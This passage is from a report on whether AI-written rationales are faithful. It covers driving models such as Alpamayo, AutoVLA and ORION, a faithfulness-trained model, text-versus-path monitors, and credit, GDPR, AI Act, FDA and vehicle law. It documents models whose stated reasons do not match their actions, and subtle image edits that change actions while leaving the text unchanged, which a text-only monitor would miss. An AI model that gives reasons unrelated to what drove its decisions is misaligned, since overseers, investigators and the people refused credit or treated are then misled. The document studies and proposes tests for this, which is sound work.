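For comparison, they blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking, calculated from the distances they report. The ORION figures come from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset, and the rest come from 349 driving events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

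| Edit to the reasoning | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten by another model | 19% | 15% | 10% | −1% |
| Decision negated by template | 18% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Decision from another scene | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Text replaced with dots | 3% | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Text deleted | 0% | 7% | 26% | 7% |

AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by losing the reasoning text than by a change in its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 was affected more by a change in meaning, and all three changes to its decision moved the path. Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as often weaker than the text suggests, since even the strongest change in meaning had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

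That comparison may make the effect look smaller than it is. Without its cameras, a car can't see the road at all, which should matter more than any change of plan. The strongest edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did. That would be a full response to an edit that calls for a nudge within a lane, but almost no response to one that turns "stop" into "carry on", because a car at 36 km/h covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds. The averages combine steering edits and speed edits, so they can't show whether the model followed the text in one case and ignored it in the other.

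The edited text also contradicts the images. If someone inserts "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is on the crossing, a well-designed car should stop anyway. If the car's path barely changes after such an edit, the text doesn't control the path, but this may be the safer behaviour.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that a separate benchmark, VLADriveBench, also found that intervening on the reasoning affected Alpamayo-1.5's actions but not ORION's. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no effect when Alpamayo-1.5 was given rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres, but tested this on only one scene. Reasoning can affect a model's actions on average without affecting them in a particular case, so an accident investigator cannot rely on the average effect to explain a single accident.

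### Left or right

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited rationales against the paths that came with them. For every scene in which the model wrote that it would move left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
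| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For the Alpamayo models, the direction stated in the rationale predicted which side the path ended on no better than chance. The median endpoints of paths with "left" in the rationale and paths with "right" were only 0.01 m apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

However, the side on which the endpoint falls is a poor measure of a small nudge. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary offset to gain clearance, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane before the 6.4 seconds are up. A bend in the road also shifts the endpoint. A car that travels 60 m along a right-hand curve with a radius of 300 m ends up about 6 m to the right of its original heading. If it moves half a metre left within its lane to pass a truck, it still ends up 5.5 m to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction. Over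 many scenes, left and right bends would partly cancel out, but they would also scatter the endpoints so widely that a half-metre shift would be hard to detect in 155 of them.

AutoVLA did well on the same PhysicalAI-AV events, so the roads alone can't explain the Alpamayo results. But AutoVLA stated a direction in only half as many scenes as Alpamayo-1.5, perhaps because it mostly did so for real turns, which the endpoint captures well. It also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. That would explain how a model can describe its direction accurately but hardly react when someone changes the decision in its text.

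Human judges found much better agreement for Alpamayo-1.5. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of rationales and paths from simulations of real drives, then excluded 50 whose rationales were inaccurate about the scene, unsafe or incoherent. In 74 of the remaining 100, the path matched the stated manoeuvre. This figure covers every kind of manoeuvre, including simple ones such as following the car ahead, so it can't be compared directly with the 46%, but it suggests that much of the apparent contradiction comes from the endpoint measure. A mismatch in 26 of 100 usable rationales is still far too many for an engineer to treat the log as a record of the car's planned manoeuvres.

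### Removing the object

A rationale also contains a claim about the scene. If a model writes that it is moving over because of a truck, the truck should affect its decision to move over. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to erase objects that the models had named, along with their shadows and reflections, and reran the models. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

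None of the new rationales treated the erased object as still there, but the paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same. The problem with bends does not affect this example, since both paths are on the same road. The researchers illustrate such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

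The models stop mentioning a truck once it has been erased, which is reassuring. But a model that only described what was in view would do the same, even if the truck had never affected its path. A stricter test would also erase objects that the rationale did not mention and check whether this changed the path less.

### Models that drive well without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that a model's reasoning is a by-product of training and that its plan does not depend on it. To test this, they trained versions of the same vision-language model on about 50,000 driving samples, leaving out different kinds of information. The scores below are out of 100 and cover three seconds of driving. One test is a simulation in which the model controls the car, and the other compares the model's plan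 with a recorded drive.

| Information in training | Simulation | Recorded drive |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Images and written reasoning | 79.2 | 54.6 |

Removing either the reasoning or the images made no difference. Only removing the motion and route data hurt performance. The researchers also replaced the decision in the finished model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the scores barely changed (92.2 and 92.4). In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion. In every sample they inspected by hand, the model still reasoned correctly from the images, for example for a left turn, but its path went the other way.

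This is strong evidence that these models ignored their reasoning. It is weaker evidence about driving models in general, because a model that cannot see the road still scores 92.5 on this test. Over three seconds, carrying on as before is usually close to what a human driver did. A model trained and scored this way has little to gain from its reasoning, but one that has to handle difficult scenes might use it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* fits that possibility. Training with written reasoning reduced path error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and 12% in difficult ones, compared with training on paths alone.

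Chembu and colleagues compared 13 models to see whether those that reason better about traffic also drive better. Their questions test whether a model can tell what is affecting the car. At a junction, for example, a green light is the reason for proceeding, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked van is irrelevant. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with path error (−0.1). A sample of 13 can't rule out a moderate relationship, and a model could answer the questions badly and still drive according to its own reasoning. Still, a buyer shouldn't take good answers about traffic as a sign of good driving, or good driving as a sign that a model understands traffic.

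### One sentence for many movements

Even when a rationale agrees with the vehicle's movement, it may contain little information about it. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a separate language model only Alpamayo's rationales for 1,181 clips and asked whether each planned path would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds. The model was right 84.3% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 75.5% of the time, because only 24.5% of the paths stopped. The rationales are therefore less informative than the 84.3% accuracy implies, but they are still informative. Of the paths the model predicted would stop, 63.6% did, compared with 5.8% of those it predicted would keep moving.

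The 1,181 clips had only 258 different rationales. For 36.9% of the clips, the same wording also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common rationale, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, accompanied 245 paths that ranged from 10 m, as in a slow queue, to 208 m, as on a motorway.

That rationale could be true in all 245 clips, since drivers keep their distance both in queues and on motorways. But it is incomplete because it omits whatever determined the car's speed. An investigator could not use it to explain why a car followed at 100 km/h instead of 80.

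### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. NVIDIA's lower path errors are evidence that the reasoning is functional, but they don't establish that it is faithful. Training a model to write about trucks and traffic lights might make it better at detecting them even if its path never depends on the text it writes.

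Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where an annotator judged its reasoning to be equal to or worse than the earlier version's.

The researchers then define what a fully faithful driving model would look like. It would work through a chain in which each step depends only on the one before. From the observation $o$ it writes a scene description $z_1$, from that a justification $z_2$, from that a decision $z_3$ such as "change lane", and from the decision it produces the path $a$:

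$p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$

In a model where images could affect the car's path only through the written reasoning, the car would have to turn right if someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right" in that reasoning.

Checking this directly requires interventions, which are impractical to build into training. The researchers use a simpler check, in which a judge decides whether each of five pairs is consistent: observation and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. A rationale passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

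They offer a short proof that a faithful model would always pass. If each step gets its content only from the step before, everything in a later step can be traced back through the chain, and a perfect judge would find no inconsistency. Passing is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could write a perfectly consistent account while calculating its path in some other way.

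The proof assumes that each step agrees in meaning with the step it came from, which isn't true when a model reasons badly. Suppose the car with the misclassified cyclist drives on because its description reads "no obstacles ahead". The judge fails the description because it disagrees with the image, even though it accurately states the mistake that caused the crash. The check therefore measures soundness as well as faithfulness.

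Making a car act only on its written reasoning also carries a safety risk, because the car could not recover from errors in the text. Of the 150 rationales that Yu and colleagues examined, 43 misdescribed the scene or made claims about it that the images did not support. Carmakers may reasonably prefer a car that can act on its camera images even when they contradict its text, and accept that its log will sometimes be wrong about why it moved.

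### Training the text and the path to agree

NVIDIA tried to make a driving model's reasoning and actions agree through reinforcement learning. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a program converts the model's path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in its reasoning. The model earns a reward of 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.

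| Reward in training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Consistency with path |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning quality, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the rationales earned much better grades but became less accurate about what the car would do, a warning to any developer who trains for good explanations. Adding the consistency reward raised the score from 0.62 to 0.85, the 37% improvement that NVIDIA advertises. NVIDIA got these results with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, far smaller than Alpamayo-1.5, which has 10 billion. It also appears to have measured consistency with the same kind of matching that it used for the reward. A model can do well on such a score by learning which phrases the program matches.

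Alpamayo learned from explanations of decisions that had already been made. Human labellers and GPT-5 saw what the car did in the seconds after the key moment, identified the decision, and wrote a reason for it using only what had been visible beforehand. They could not know what the human driver had been thinking, so, as with the fertility records, the model learned from plausible reasons for someone else's choices.

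Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model for consistency along the whole chain. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label pairs as consistent or inconsistent, then used the labels to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, as a critic. Four people checked a sample of 100 rationales, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the pair. The researchers then rewarded the driving model for accurate paths and for rationales that Pinocchio judged consistent. They trained it on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

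| Reward in training | Rationales consistent throughout | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Match with reference reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper reports these gains as 4% and 18%, which are percentage-point differences from the third and second rows, respectively. Training with Pinocchio most improved the match between the path and the text. Rewarding agreement with reference reasoning did more to improve the match between the text and the scene. Almost 40% of the rationales still failed at least one check, and the paths were slightly less accurate than those of the model trained only on accuracy.

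The researchers expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they used Gemini to edit 66 scenes, adding hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and vehicles on the wrong side of the road. In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but it sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but it steered without braking, while the model trained with Pinocchio braked.

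Over all 66 scenes, the Pinocchio model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The claim that training for faithfulness made the model 1.6 times as responsive rests on this difference of about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. Gemini supplied the critic's labels, drew the hazards and judged the responses, so anything it consistently misses would affect every stage. The study shows that developers can train a model's text and path to agree more often. It does not show whether the path then depends on the text, because the researchers did not test the effect of editing the trained model's reasoning.

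### A program that reads in time

A program might be able to read the rationale before the car moves, which no person can do. Yu and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the stated manoeuvre with the planned path at every step. This check doesn't require the text to cause the path. If the text reads "stop" but the path continues, one of them is probably wrong, and the car could switch to a simpler backup system.

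Among the 100 usable rationales, paths that didn't match the rationale were unsafe more often (7 of 26, or 27%) than paths that did (2 of 74, or 3%). The monitor worked best when it received the path's position relative to the lane, so that it wouldn't mistake a bend for a lane change. This raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed mismatches and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the judging model, but false alarms were still common.

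Monitoring is also harder in a real car, where the unreliable third of the rationales has not been removed beforehand. The unreliable rationales are concentrated in the manoeuvres where help would be most useful. Only 16 of 42 rationales for lane changes were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 for staying in lane. And when the vision system misses a cyclist, the text and path can match, with both directing the car straight ahead. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that training methods and monitors of this kind encourage or measure consistency, while guarantees come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model.

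Researchers have tested robot arms much less, and there seem to be no comparable experiments with drones. Yu and colleagues describe a tabletop robot whose control software generates several possible movements, simulates their results and picks one that fits the written plan. This made the robot more robust. Feng and colleagues studied InstructVLA, a model for robot arms that writes one short sentence, such as "I will move the cup to the sink", for 16 steps of movement. The sentence doesn't describe the grip or the route, so it could still be true if the robot knocked over a glass on the way.

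For both InstructVLA and Alpamayo, Feng and colleagues found that deliberate, subtle changes to the camera images could greatly alter the planned movement while leaving the wording of the rationale unchanged. A monitor that reads only the text would miss this, but one that compares the text with the planned path could still detect a mismatch, such as a rationale that includes "stop" when the path has the car driving on.

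## What existing law requires of explanations

A law can require a decision-maker to give the true reasons for a decision, or only reasons that people can understand. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the rules below without language models in mind, and no court seems to have applied any of them to a model-written rationale. The last column of the table is therefore interpretation, although the wording of the credit rule leaves little doubt.

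| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would a plausible but unfaithful rationale satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices (Regulation B) | In force | No |
| EU right to information about automated decisions (GDPR) | In force | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Start in December 2027 or in 2028 | Possibly, if nobody presents it as the cause |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | May already apply | Probably not |
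| US test for software whose advice doctors can review | In force | Probably |
| US medical boards' policy on AI | Advisory, from 2024 | Yes, but it doesn't excuse the doctor |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | They don't seem to cover written reasoning |

### Credit refusals in the United States

An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

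Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to a legal duty of faithfulness, though a limited one. The lender has to disclose only the principal reasons, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. But it can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of her car.

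Under the notes to Regulation B's sample forms, a lender does not comply by ticking reasons on a checklist if those were not the factors it used.

#### A refusal with the wrong reasons

Suppose a woman applies for a $12,000 loan and the bank lets a language model decide. The model rejects her application, citing her debts, which are high for her income, and her eight months in her current job. Both facts are correct, and a cautious lender might well refuse the loan because of them. The bank copies these reasons into its notice.

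To find out whether the notice is accurate, the bank has to know what drove the refusal. The commentary describes how a lender with a traditional scorecard can do this. It compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who passed narrowly, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. With invented numbers and a pass mark of 140:

| Factor | Her points | Average for narrow passes | Shortfall |
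|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 33 | 36 | 3 |
| Recent overdrafts | 11 | 56 | 45 |
| Total | 86 | 142 | 56 |

Her overdrafts account for 45 of the 56 missing points, so they are the principal reason.

A language model doesn't award points, but the bank can run a counterfactual test. It submits the application 100 times unchanged, then 100 times with each factor set to a value typical of narrowly approved applicants. Suppose it gets these results:

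| Version of the application | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 |
| Lower debts | 6 |
| Longer time in job | 4 |
| No overdrafts | 88 |

The overdrafts again decided the outcome, and the notice doesn't mention them. It therefore breaks the rule, even though both of its statements about her are true and would justify a refusal.

The commentary allows various methods for choosing the reasons, but it addresses scorecards, so it is uncertain whether a regulator would accept this method. The bank would also have to change factors in combination, because two of them might each be enough for a refusal. Still, the example shows that a bank can meet the duty with an unfaithful model. The law requires the lender to give true reasons, and the lender can base its notice on the test results rather than the model's rationale.

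If the test had shown that her religion changed the decision, as religion did on average in the earlier loan experiment, an accurate notice would not have made the refusal legal, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits denying credit on the basis of religion.

#### When a loan officer makes the decision

The answer may change if a person makes the decision. Under the commentary, the reasons must then relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". Suppose a loan officer reads the model's rationale, checks the applicant's debts and job history, and refuses the loan because of them. The same notice would then be accurate because it gives the officer's reasons, even though the rationale misstated the model's.

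That looks like a loophole, but it has limits. If the officer approves whatever the model recommends, it's hard to describe her as the person making the decision. And when an application passes through two stages, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model rejected the application before the officer saw it, the bank would have to report the factors that moved the model. (This too is interpretation, since the commentary describes scoring systems and human judgement, and a language model doesn't fit neatly into either category.)

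#### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's past guidance on AI includes *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which took the position that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first issued in 2023, dealt with lenders that rely on the sample forms. Industry lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty.

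The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal may mean that the bureau is less interested in enforcing the rule against lenders that use AI. It did not change the rule, because the accuracy requirement comes from the commentary, which the bureau left in place.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made about them solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. On its own, this wording might allow an explanation that is clear but false.

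The EU's highest court interpreted them in February 2025, in a case about something much like an unfaithful rationale. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK indicated that her credit standing was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal. An Austrian court asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can find out whether the decision was really based on it. The court pointed out that any company could otherwise supply incorrect information.

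In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the Austrian court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the real one, the company would have to explain how it had arrived at the real result and why the two differed.

The word "actually" seems to rule out unfaithful rationales. The judges also required the explanation to let the person understand which of her data the company used in the decision. A rationale that cites debts when overdrafts decided the case fails to do that, even if the bank truthfully says that its procedure was to have a language model weigh up the application.

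The judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent a customer tens of thousands of tokens of raw reasoning would probably break the rule, even if every line were faithful. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The reruns in the loan example provide this information, so a bank could use the same test for its American notices and its European explanations.

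CK has a right to a true explanation but less power to check whether it is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The EU judges did not adopt this proposal. When a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore have to rely on the regulator or court to find out whether the explanation was true.

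The GDPR right is also limited to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply when a clerk signs whatever the model recommends, but it probably does not apply when a doctor seriously considers a suggested diagnosis and then makes her own.

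The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that critics thought would weaken Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions. A draft compromise between member states left that change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to more decisions that involve people, but it is less explicit about whether explanations must be true. Article 13 requires developers to make "high-risk" systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". These systems include AI for assessing credit and for helping judges apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too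 much, and override it.

Neither article requires a system to state what caused its output. Whether an unfaithful rationale breaches them probably depends on how the developer presents it. If the developer labelled a model's legal argument "why the model reached this result" and a judge took it for the model's actual reason, the judge would have misinterpreted the output and the developer would be partly to blame. The same text could comply with both articles if the developer labelled it as an argument for the judge to check and warned that it might not reflect what caused the result.

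Article 86 is closer to the GDPR. A person adversely affected by a decision can require the organisation that used a high-risk system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. A court could reasonably give "meaningful" the same reading as in CK's case, which would rule out a false account of the system's role. But the article doesn't contain the words "actually applied", and a bank could argue that the main elements of the decision are the loan officer's reasons, regardless of what determined the model's output.

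Lawmakers have postponed most of these requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law known as the AI omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices now start in 2028.

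It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. It is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, in a section on remedies, and the original Act set its start date as 2 August 2026. Delaying the obligations for high-risk systems does not by itself delay the right to an explanation, so on this reading people can already use it. A company might reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules defining the category apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives this reply some support, because it describes the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed.

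### Software that a doctor can check

In the US, software that recommends diagnoses or treatments can count as a medical device, which means the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. To qualify, the software must work with ordinary medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and must support a health professional's judgement. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

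This is a condition for avoiding regulation, not a general duty to explain. A developer whose software fails the test can still sell it, but has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

The "basis" of a recommendation might mean what caused it or what supports it. The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, mostly fits the second meaning. The FDA published this nonbinding guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It advises developers to describe the intended patients, the required inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. It also advises that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data.

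In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in clinical guidelines. A conventional program selects the treatments by applying those criteria, so the two meanings of "basis" refer to the same thing. A language model could select a treatment because the referral note mentioned it, then write a correct comparison with the guidelines. A doctor could independently review that comparison and find nothing wrong with it.

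An unfaithful rationale of this kind would probably pass. The statutory test is whether the developer intends the doctor to be able to review the basis for the recommendation, which doesn't clearly require the model to have used that basis. The FDA also considers it helpful for doctors to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient" and expects developers to identify the inputs that generate a recommendation. A rationale that conceals the note's influence neither explains the logic nor identifies the note as an input, but a developer could still truthfully list the whole patient record as the input.

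The 2026 guidance makes this gap more important in one respect. Software that gives a single diagnosis or treatment still fails one of the four criteria, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Many language models produce a single diagnosis followed by a written argument.

The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. It doesn't accept that a doctor has time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation, and it notes that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have to act quickly. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the agency now considers urgency as part of the independent-review test. Software that warns of a heart attack within the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, however good its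 explanation. Software that reads scans, as GPT-4 did in the experiment with radiologists, and software that advises patients directly also remain devices.

### The doctor's own reasons

Professional rules hold the person who acts responsible. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, adopted a policy stating that the "physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). The federation accepted that doctors may be unable to explain exactly how a system reached its recommendation, but said they must still interpret the output and justify their own decisions. The policy is advice to the state boards, which set their own rules.

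A doctor can meet that standard even if the model's rationale is unfaithful. If she verifies the findings and has good medical grounds to operate, it doesn't matter to the board that the model copied the diagnosis from a referral note. A persuasive rationale does not excuse her if she lacks those grounds.

The policy relies on doctors to tell good advice from bad, and Ashoo, a physician, doubts that they reliably can. In one study he cites, which used simulated cases, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. In another, physicians with 20 hours of training in AI were 76% accurate when some of the model's advice was wrong, compared with 90% in the control group. Neither study tested whether faithful explanations would have helped, but they suggest that making the doctor responsible is not enough to protect the patient.

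In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers to verify a model's output to a degree that suits the task. A lawyer who files a sound argument with genuine citations has done nothing wrong, even if the model reached its conclusion by different reasoning. Government officials have less freedom because a court may reject a contrived reason for their decision, as the US Supreme Court did in the census case, Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). The same would presumably apply if a model wrote the reason.

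### Vehicles

Vehicle regulators are mainly concerned with how a car behaves. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two instruments. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The treaty behind it gives those countries six months to object, so it could not take effect before late December 2026. The second, a global technical regulation, binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into their own law.

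According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on a company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars on the road. The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as "a structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

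The cars must also record data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises an earlier draft, which required them to store "safety-relevant" data on the driving system's performance. National rules are similar. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires automated cars to store the time and position when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when a fault occurs. US rules on event data recorders specify measurements such as speed and braking.

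None of these rules appears to require a car to record its written reasoning, or that reasoning to be faithful. Even a duty to record it would not help much with faithfulness. In the earlier example of the misclassified cyclist, a recorder that stored "no obstacles ahead" would have accurately recorded what the model wrote.

Written reasoning could become legally important if a manufacturer relies on it in a safety case. For example, the manufacturer might argue that its cars are safe partly because engineers can read the logs after a near miss and repair the fault before anyone is hurt. That argument depends on the logs recording the real cause. An assessor could fairly ask for evidence that they do, such as results from tests that erase the named object or rewrite the stated decision. Plausible rationales would not provide that evidence. A manufacturer that never mentions the written reasoning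 in its safety case would probably not have to show anything about it.

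## Faithfulness standards for different uses of a rationale

A carmaker that cites its driving logs as evidence of safety, or a hospital that tells its doctors why a model chose a diagnosis, should be able to show that the text can be trusted. Barez and colleagues propose that people stop treating a chain-of-thought as a sufficient explanation, test its faithfulness with methods suited to the decision, and report the results alongside any claim that the reasoning explains the model. They don't specify which tests to run or what results would be good enough.

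They describe how useful a flawed rationale can still be. If a hint determined the answer but the text gives other reasons for it, they call the text "actively misleading". If the model silently corrects a mistake, as when it writes 16 cm for the third side of the triangle but later adds 13, the text is partly useful because the answer is right. If the text omits a shortcut the model used, they consider it incomplete but not false, and useful once someone has validated it.

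Starting from the reader's intended use of the text makes more sense than starting from the defect, as that classification does. The reader usually doesn't know the defect in advance, and the same defect can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

No one seems to have published a full set of standards on that basis, so the table below combines several sources, starting with the proposals by Barez and colleagues. The standard for checking an answer follows Fok and Weld's argument about verification, and the standard for predicting a model's answers follows Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). The tests for faults, bias and misconduct come from experiments by Manalu, by Arcuschin, and by Linzmayer and Elhadad. The standard for giving reasons comes from US credit law. The last column is mostly a matter of judgement.

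| Use of the rationale | What the text must do | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one answer | Give sound reasons that the reader can verify | Compare how often readers accept right and wrong answers with and without the text | Show the answer alone, or the evidence for several answers |
| Predicting the model's other answers | Let a reader foresee what the model will do when the case changes | Have readers predict its answers to altered cases with and without the text | Test the model on such cases directly |
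| Finding a fault | Correctly report what the suspected part of the system did | Remove the cited object or rewrite the cited step, then rerun the case | Treat the log as a source of guesses, and record the part's own output |
| Auditing for bias | Nothing, if the auditor can rerun cases | Change one attribute in pairs of cases and compare the decisions | Correct or withdraw the model, however fair its rationales look |
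| Giving reasons to the person affected | Name the factors that decided the outcome | Change each factor, alone and in combination, and rerun the case | Write the notice from the reruns, or have a person decide afresh |
| Watching for misconduct | Contain enough for a monitor to recognise it | Plant known misconduct and count catches and false alarms | Monitor the model's actions, and limit what it can do unsupervised |
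| Supporting a safety case | Affect the output as claimed, and disclose the relevant hazards | Rewrite the stated decision, add hazards, and test activations where possible | Drop the claim and rely on tests of behaviour |

A hospital that uses rationales only to help doctors check diagnoses can skip faithfulness tests. It still has to test whether the rationales help doctors reject wrong answers, because a persuasive rationale can fail to do that even when everything in it is true.

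### What a threshold would mean

A standard such as "95% faithful" means little unless it specifies which influence the test covers, in what kind of case, and which text the tester reads. For the surgeon whose model copies diagnoses from referral notes, a usable threshold might be that the text she sees mentions the note in at least 90% of cases where a mistaken note changes the model's answer.

The hospital should derive that 10% from the harm it is prepared to accept. As an invented example, suppose that the model assesses 10,000 patients a year and that mistaken notes lead it to a wrong diagnosis for 100 of them. Half of the surgeons would have caught the error if they had known about the note's influence, and routine scans catch 80% of the errors anyway. If the rationale omits the note in a share $u$ of these cases, the number of patients harmed by the omission each year is

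$100 \times u \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 10u$

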